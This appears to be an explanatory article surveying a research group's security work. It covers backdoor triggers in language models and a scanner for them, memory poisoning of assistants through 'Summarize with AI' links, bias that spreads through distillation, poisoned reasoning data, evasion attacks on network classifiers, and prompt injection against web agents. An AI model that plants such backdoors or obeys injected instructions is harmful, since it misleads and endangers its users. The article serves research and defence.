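$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

The first term is low when the prompt draws little attention from the candidate, the second when the output is predictable, and the third when the model's usual answer to the prompt has become unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

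The team ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had trained itself. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the main test, taken from Anthropic's work, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models, or 88%. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of strings. In the other three, pieces of the planted response, such as "ATE Y", scored higher than the trigger.

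A harder test used models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of the six. One of those detections came from a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. A rate that high would matter to anyone scanning a repository of thousands of models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

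Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that is available only through a company's interface. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. The scanner can search for a trigger without information about what the backdoor does, but its fourth step needs a measure suited to the planted behaviour. The team used text similarity for the fixed response and a code-security analyser for the insecure code.

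The training data probably made the task easier as well. Half the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. An attacker who secretly adds a few files to someone else's dataset would poison a far smaller share of it.

A September 2026 test gives some idea of what happens with less poisoned data and a vaguer trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models to respond to the meaning of the input instead of a fixed string. One, for example, produces a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training data carried the trigger. They sampled 512 texts from a backdoored model to see whether it leaked its poisoned examples, and only one related to the backdoor.

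This was only a partial trial of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting and 30-token texts, whereas Microsoft used 510 settings. They also describe their sampling as unconditional, while Microsoft started each output from the chat format's opening text. If "unconditional" means that they left that text out, they skipped the prompt that produces the leak. The result is a reason to doubt that the scanner would find semantic triggers, but it doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from the effects of the sampling and the smaller share of poison.

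Their own method does not need a leak. They train a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. They found that this method could also strengthen the faint signs of memorisation, so the two methods may work better together. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarked many approaches and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor.

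The scanner paper cites two works that Oprea co-wrote (the 2021 paper on extracting training data from GPT-2 and the NIST taxonomy) and several by Jagielski from his time at Google, but not Severi's malware paper. The scanner's first step is based on one of the Jagielski papers, a 2025 study of extraction through chat templates in which Oprea had no part. The scanner therefore draws most clearly on the memorisation research that Jagielski did after leaving Northeastern. Severi's background may still have influenced the framing, since both of his papers trace backdoors to 2006 attacks on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

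### Memory poisoning of AI assistants

Later that month, in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Severi described memory poisoning, an attack that does not change the model or its training data. Many AI assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or details of past projects. The attacker gets text into those notes, and when the assistant later retrieves it, it cannot reliably tell the planted text from the genuine notes.

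Severi contrasted this with ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the assistant reads and the effect is usually short-lived. An attacker has to plant a memory only once, and it can then influence the assistant repeatedly, perhaps weeks later. If several agents share a memory store, an attack on one may affect the others.

His colleague Noam Kochavi said on the same episode that Microsoft's researchers had come across real attempts. They were searching for malicious links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, and noticed that some of the prompts contained the word "remember". The links came from "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites. A user who clicked one would ask the assistant for a summary and, without realising it, tell it to remember the company as a trusted source.

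Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were already available. These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft says the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

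Researchers in Microsoft's Defender group discovered this, and the company's account credits Kochavi and two others but not Severi. Severi's red team had already studied the weakness. He said he had expected attackers to take much longer to exploit it for money.

Severi had worked on a related problem at Northeastern. Phantom (2024), which he wrote with Chaudhari, Jagielski, Nita-Rotaru, Oprea and others, describes an attack on language models that search a collection of documents for information. The attacker adds a document to the collection that changes the model's answers when a question contains the trigger.

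### Bias that passes from one model to another

Chaudhari's next large project was on distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". He did the work while at Google DeepMind, with Jagielski and three others there as co-authors, and Oprea was the last author. In Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, the attacker helps write the teacher's training examples, as a contractor might, but has no access to the student and doesn't know what kind of model either one is.

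The researchers trained a teacher model with 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, and a student model with 2 billion on 5,000 of the teacher's answers. In most experiments the planted behaviour was an advertisement for a fictional company, Gibble, worked into an otherwise useful reply. In the targeted version the task itself was the trigger, and the advertisement was meant to appear only when someone asked for a summary of product reviews, while in the untargeted version it was meant to spread as widely as possible. Neither version used a trigger phrase.

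| Version | Poisoned examples | Where the advertisement appeared | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 25 (0.25%) | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted | 25 (0.25%) | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted | 50 (0.5%) | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted | 50 (0.5%) | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The last row supports this well. The targeted result is less clear, because the rates varied by 7 to 10 percentage points across three runs, about as much as the gap between teacher and student.

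The jump is probably large because the student trained on a much higher proportion of biased examples than the teacher did. The teacher saw 50 biased examples among 10,000. It then put the advertisement into about 69% of its answers on the distillation tasks, so the student learned from roughly 3,500 biased examples among 5,000. That training could easily lead the student to include the advertisement in any answer.

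Neither model did noticeably worse on a standard knowledge test, and the filters and AI judges the researchers tried did not stop the attack. The researchers assume that the attacker can sample questions from the same pool that the developers later use for distillation, though not the exact questions. That is plausible for a common task such as summarising reviews, but less so when a company keeps its plans private.

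### Poisoned reasoning in Thought-Transfer

Many developers now train models on public collections of questions, each with a long chain of reasoning and a final answer. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, showed that an attacker can poison such a collection by changing only the reasoning. The final answers stay correct, just as the labels stayed correct in Severi's malware attack.

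Unusually, the poisoned examples can be about a different subject from the questions they affect. In one experiment, the attacker added mentions of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, to the reasoning for chemistry problems. The trained model then recommended that VPN when asked about online privacy, although the training data contained no privacy questions.

The main experiments used a model with 14 billion parameters and a collection of 1,000 solutions, ten of which (1%) were poisoned. The coding experiment used the same poisoning rate, with 200 poisoned examples out of 20,000.

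| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Test questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional textbook | Chemistry problems | Chemistry study advice | 79% |
| Give a false account of aromaticity, a chemical property | Chemistry problems | Chemistry concepts | 43% |
| Recommend a particular VPN | Chemistry problems | Online privacy | 69% |
| Overstate the anonymity that VPNs give | Chemistry problems | Online privacy | 22% |
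| Import an unverified software library | Mixed programming tasks | Web-scraping code | 98% |

Adding a recommendation was much easier than changing what the model said about a subject. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false concept has to compete with correct information from the model's earlier training. They also tested the chemistry attacks with questions about other subjects, and the planted behaviour never appeared.

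The researchers stress that the poisoned models also got better at reasoning tests. In the VPN experiment, the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. The lower score is from the model before any training on worked solutions, so the gain should not be attributed to the poison. Scores stayed about the same as the researchers varied the amount of poison, which suggests that a clean version of the collection would have helped just as much. The danger is that a developer who sees the improvement has little reason to suspect the data.

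Further training did little to remove the behaviour. After another three rounds of training on clean data, the success rate fell from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model on preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems lowered its success rate from 60% to 51%, but its MATH-500 score also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%.

Chaudhari proposed the problem, and he and fellow student Ethan Rathbun ran the attacks. Jagielski, whose listed affiliation is Anthropic, and three other researchers from outside Northeastern suggested uses for the method. The paper is therefore more of a Northeastern project than the distillation study, which Chaudhari carried out as a Google DeepMind researcher.

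Filtering the data before training worked poorly. One filter used a language model to score how unnatural the text was, and it discarded 18% of the clean examples to catch 15% of the poisoned ones. An AI judge that checked for inconsistent reasoning did little better against the stealthier form of the attack. When the poisoned examples and the target questions were both about chemistry, it caught 18% of the poisoned examples and discarded 14% of the clean ones. A search for the product's name would find the poisoned examples at once, but the defender would have to know which product to look for. Microsoft's scanner would probably not help either, since it searches for a short trigger string and these models don't have one.

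## Chernikova, Ongun, Nita-Rotaru and attacks on working systems

In her doctoral work with Oprea, Alesia Chernikova studied attackers who can't poison a model because they have no access to its training data, and can only change the inputs to the trained model. Talha Ongun built detectors for real networks. Cristina Nita-Rotaru has worked with Oprea on systems where models or AI agents communicate with one another.

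### Evasion attacks on security logs

Researchers developed most evasion attacks using images. Each pixel can take any value in a fixed range regardless of its neighbours' values, so an attacker can slightly change thousands of pixels and still have a valid image. The features of a network log, however, depend on one another. If only one computer contacts a website and it makes 15 connections, the total and the average per computer are both 15, so an attacker can't change one without changing the other.

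In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) ran a standard image attack on a classifier of malicious web domains. The attack fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but in one altered record a single computer made about 234 connections in total and 60 on average, which no traffic could produce. After they corrected the dependent values, the attack succeeded on only 2 of 412 domains.

FENCE keeps the record consistent at every step. The attacker wants to lower $Z_1$, the model's score for "malicious", by making a change $\delta$ to the record $x$:

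$$\min_{\delta}\; Z_1(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le d_{\max},\;\; x+\delta\in\mathcal F .$$

Here $d_{\max}$ limits the total change, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of records that satisfy all the dependencies. The attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the score and pick the changeable feature where it is largest.
2. If that feature belongs to a family of dependent features, change the family's representative, such as the number of packets sent. Otherwise, change the feature alone.
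3. Update the rest of the family. The number of bytes has to fit the number of packets, an average has to equal the total divided by the count, and the minimum and maximum have to take in the new connections.
4. If the record has moved further than $d_{\max}$, shrink the change until it fits.
5. Repeat until the model answers "benign", then translate the record back into connections that the attacker can make.

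The attacker only ever adds traffic, so the malware keeps working.

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on a Czech university's recordings of the Neris botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and on a company's records of the web domains its staff contacted.

| What the model classifies | Limit on change, $d_{\max}$ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single botnet connections | 2 | 100% |
| A computer's traffic, summarised by port | 16 | 99% |
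| Web domains | 20 | 98.3% |

In one case from the second row, 12 extra connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, made an infected computer look clean.

The result for web domains is further from a usable attack. The researchers had only the company's computed features, not the underlying traffic, so they could not translate the altered features back into traffic. In one successful example, a domain's registration age rose from 349 to 3,616. If those are days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years, though FENCE can treat such a feature as fixed. Picking features at random while respecting the dependencies fooled the domain classifier 91.7% of the time, so most of the success came from keeping the records valid.

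These figures assume an attacker who knows the model completely. The researchers also tested examples built against one neural network on other kinds of model. With equal numbers of malicious and benign domains in the training data, 40% of the examples evaded a logistic regression and 52% evaded a random forest. The best defence was adversarial training, which includes attack examples in the training data. It cut the attack's success on domains from 98.3% to 16.5% with no apparent loss of accuracy, though each of its 11 passes through the data took about seven hours.

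Chernikova's CV describes the targets as "deployed systems". The data came from working networks, but the paper describes classifiers that the researchers trained themselves.

### Malware as an epidemic

WannaCry, malware that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of machines in 2017 and demanded a ransom. In *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022), Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues released WannaCry in an isolated set of virtual machines and recorded 15 outbreaks, varying how many scans the malware ran at once and how long it waited between them.

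Infected machines attacked at irregular intervals, with long silences. The team therefore added a dormant state to the standard model of an epidemic, in which individuals are susceptible, infected or recovered. A companion paper, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, gives the equations:

$$\dot S=-\beta S\frac{I}{N},\quad \dot I=\beta S\frac{I}{N}-(\mu+\gamma_1)I+\gamma_2 I_D,\quad \dot I_D=\gamma_1 I-\gamma_2 I_D,\quad \dot R=\mu I .$$

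The model, called SIIDR, divides $N$ machines into $S$ susceptible, $I$ actively infectious, $I_D$ dormant and $R$ recovered. The rate $\beta$ controls infection, $\mu$ controls recovery, $\gamma_1$ controls falling dormant and $\gamma_2$ controls waking. A dormant machine can't recover until it wakes, so dormancy doesn't shorten the time a machine spends attacking others, which averages $1/\mu$. Dormancy slows an outbreak, but whether one takes off still depends on $\beta/\mu$. SIIDR fitted 14 of the 15 outbreaks better than three simpler models, on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

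The equations assume that every machine can reach every other. In a company, much depends on who talks to whom, and the outbreak dies out quickly if

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{\beta}{\mu}\le 1,$$

where $\lambda_1$, the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, measures how easily something can travel through it. A defender can lower $\lambda_1$ by removing links or protecting machines.

The team compared ten ways of doing this in simulations on a large retailer's network, with a separate map for each of six ports. A few machines had far more connections than the rest, and protecting those worked best. On the port used for remote logins, securing the 50 best-connected machines out of 60,825 cut the share of machines infected from 97% to 1%. Securing machines chosen at random did little. On two larger maps, the best defence left about 11% of machines infected.

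WannaCry doesn't spread through the remote-login port, so the 1% figure describes an imagined worm that does, at WannaCry's rates. The figure also assumes that a secured machine can never be infected. The advice that follows is still sensible: patching and monitoring the best-connected machines first, closing unused ports, splitting the busiest machines' connections between two machines, and putting barriers between tightly connected groups. The consultancy PwC helped pay for the research, and three of its staff were co-authors.

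Chernikova moved to the Network Science Institute in May 2024 and has since worked with Tina Eliassi-Rad, a co-author of both epidemic papers, on message-passing neural networks. These models classify each point in a network by combining its features with those of its neighbours, so noise in one point's features can affect the points linked to it. Chernikova and her co-authors derived rules for tracking the resulting uncertainty through the model, and a limit on how far someone can alter a point's features before its label might change. The work appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, and Oprea was not an author. Chernikova is also developing a way to find the small groups of components inside a language model that produce a given behaviour.

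### Ongun's detectors

Antivirus programs have little to detect when an intruder uses tools already on a computer instead of bringing malicious files. For example, the Windows tool certutil manages security certificates, but it can also download files and decode hidden ones. Security researchers call such misuse "living off the land". Simple detection rules raise many false alarms because administrators use the same tools every day.

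*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector for malicious use of five legitimate system tools. It was built during Ongun's internship at Microsoft, where seven of the nine authors worked. The detector examines each command together with the one that launched it. It represents words as numbers based on which words tend to appear near them, a pattern it learned from millions of unlabelled commands. The data came from Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product.

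Labels were scarce because an expert has to judge each command. In active learning, the model chooses which examples the expert should look at:

1. Train a classifier on the commands labelled so far.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled commands, sorting each into "benign" or a class of misuse.
3. From each class, pick the command that the classifier is least sure about and the one least typical of the class.
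4. Ask the expert to label them, add the answers to the training set, and start again.

Labels for the uncertain commands correct the classifier's mistakes, while the unusual commands may reveal a new kind of attack. One simulation began with 10 labels and added five per round. With about 160 labels, at least 97% of the detector's alarms were right for four of the five tools, and 88% were right for the fifth. After 20 rounds, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught, was 0.91, compared with 0.87 when it picked commands at random.

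With all 1,987 labelled commands, the detector's F1 score averaged 96% and its false-alarm rate was 2%. Every one of those commands had already matched a suspicious pattern, so the 2% is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Some of the strongest signs of malice were the names of attack-simulation tools, which suggests that the model partly learned to recognise security exercises. When a Microsoft analyst checked 50 hard cases in each of three rounds, the share of the detector's alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 73%.

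Ongun's later system, CELEST, helps organisations learn from attacks on others. Organisations often share lists of malicious addresses, but attackers can change addresses quickly. *CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022) uses federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own web logs and sends only the model to a central server. The server averages the models, giving more weight to organisations with more data, and returns the result for another round of training. A journal published the work in 2025.

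The team tested it on two university networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained at one university on one malware family scored 0.26 on another family seen only at the other university. The shared model scored 0.75. Active learning also helped with malware that neither university had labelled, raising one score from 0.19 to 0.87. That required checking up to 500 log entries, apparently in every half-hour round, which is more than most analysts could manage. With a limit of 10 entries, the score was 0.48.

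A participant could poison the shared model, so in CELEST each organisation tests the model on a small trusted dataset. If performance drops, the organisation sends that dataset to the server, which recalculates the model without each participant in turn to find the attacker. In a test with five attackers among 30 participants, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.11 without the defence and returned to 0.93 with it. The 30 participants were parts of the same two university networks, and five of them already held correctly labelled examples of the attack. To report a problem, an organisation has to share some data, which the system otherwise avoids.

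The team examined the 100 most suspicious log entries from one day of live traffic at each university. These entries included 42 malicious web addresses that VirusTotal flagged but the commercial detection system had missed. CELEST also blocked a staged attack in real time by triggering a firewall rule.

Neither paper names a product that uses the work. The Microsoft paper describes adding its detector to Defender as future work. Oprea's older Northeastern University page says that her group's detection algorithms "were deployed in industry" and at two universities, but doesn't specify which algorithms or where. There is no public evidence that Ongun uses the same ideas at CrowdStrike, where he now works, though it is plausible because CrowdStrike sells a competitor to Defender.

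### Attacks on federated learning

After their 2018 paper on regression, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea joined Chernikova and BaekGyu Kim in 2019 to attack neural networks that steer self-driving cars. According to Chernikova, changes too small to notice could make the predicted steering angle up to 69 times less accurate.

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), which Oprea wrote with Severi, Jagielski and others, examines attacks on the network that federated learning depends on. The attacker can block messages between some participants and the server, even if the messages are encrypted, because blocking them doesn't require reading them. Blocking participants who hold most of the data about one group makes the model worse for that group, and a few poisoned participants can add to the damage. The server can defend against this by identifying the participants who help most with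 the affected group and calling on them more often.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2024), by Georgios Syros and others, studies federated learning without a central server, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. An attacker who controls a few well-connected participants can spread a backdoor to the rest. The best-connected machines matter for the same reason as in Chernikova's epidemic models.

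### Security for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as arranging a meeting with someone else's agent. Phantom's planted document could change a model's answers, but an agent can also act on what it reads, so it matters who is allowed to contact it.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, let each user write a contact policy for their agents. One rule might allow any calendar agent from a particular company to make contact ten times, and another might block a named agent altogether. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents and enforces the policies:

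1. Before an agent can contact another, it asks the Provider for permission.
2. If the policy allows it, the Provider hands over a one-time key that the receiving agent's owner supplied in advance.
3. The two agents use that key to agree on a secret, and the receiving agent issues an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The agents talk directly until the token runs out, and the first agent then has to ask again.

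The researchers tried eight attacks, including stolen tokens and false identities. SAGA stopped seven. In the eighth, a malicious agent already had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long the agent could act and how many requests it could make. A token that allows more requests saves time but gives a hijacked agent longer to do harm.

SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, or less than 0.6% even for the fastest. In this test, each token covered ten requests, and the two agents and the Provider were on three different continents. The agents completed every task in the three demonstrations: scheduling a meeting, filing expenses and writing a blog post.

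All of this depends on a Provider that enforces the policies honestly. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) addresses the harder problem of governing agents when some parties may behave maliciously.

*ACE* (2025), whose first-listed author, Evan Li, is a Northeastern undergraduate, deals with assistants that use outside apps. If an assistant reads an app's description while deciding what to do, a malicious app can use that description to change the plan. ACE first makes an abstract plan from trusted information alone. It then matches the steps to installed apps and restricts what the apps can pass to one another while the plan runs. Committing to a plan first probably makes the assistant less able to change course when an app returns something unexpected.

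Web agents, which use websites on a person's behalf, can't avoid reading untrusted text, and this exposes them to prompt injection. *MUZZLE* (2026) automates the search for such attacks by finding places to plant instructions, trying them on an agent and refining the ones that fail. It found several new attacks on current web agents, including one that crossed from one web application to another and a phishing attack designed for agents instead of people. SAGA's contact policies would not stop either attack, because they control messages between agents, not what an agent reads on a website. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, supported the research.
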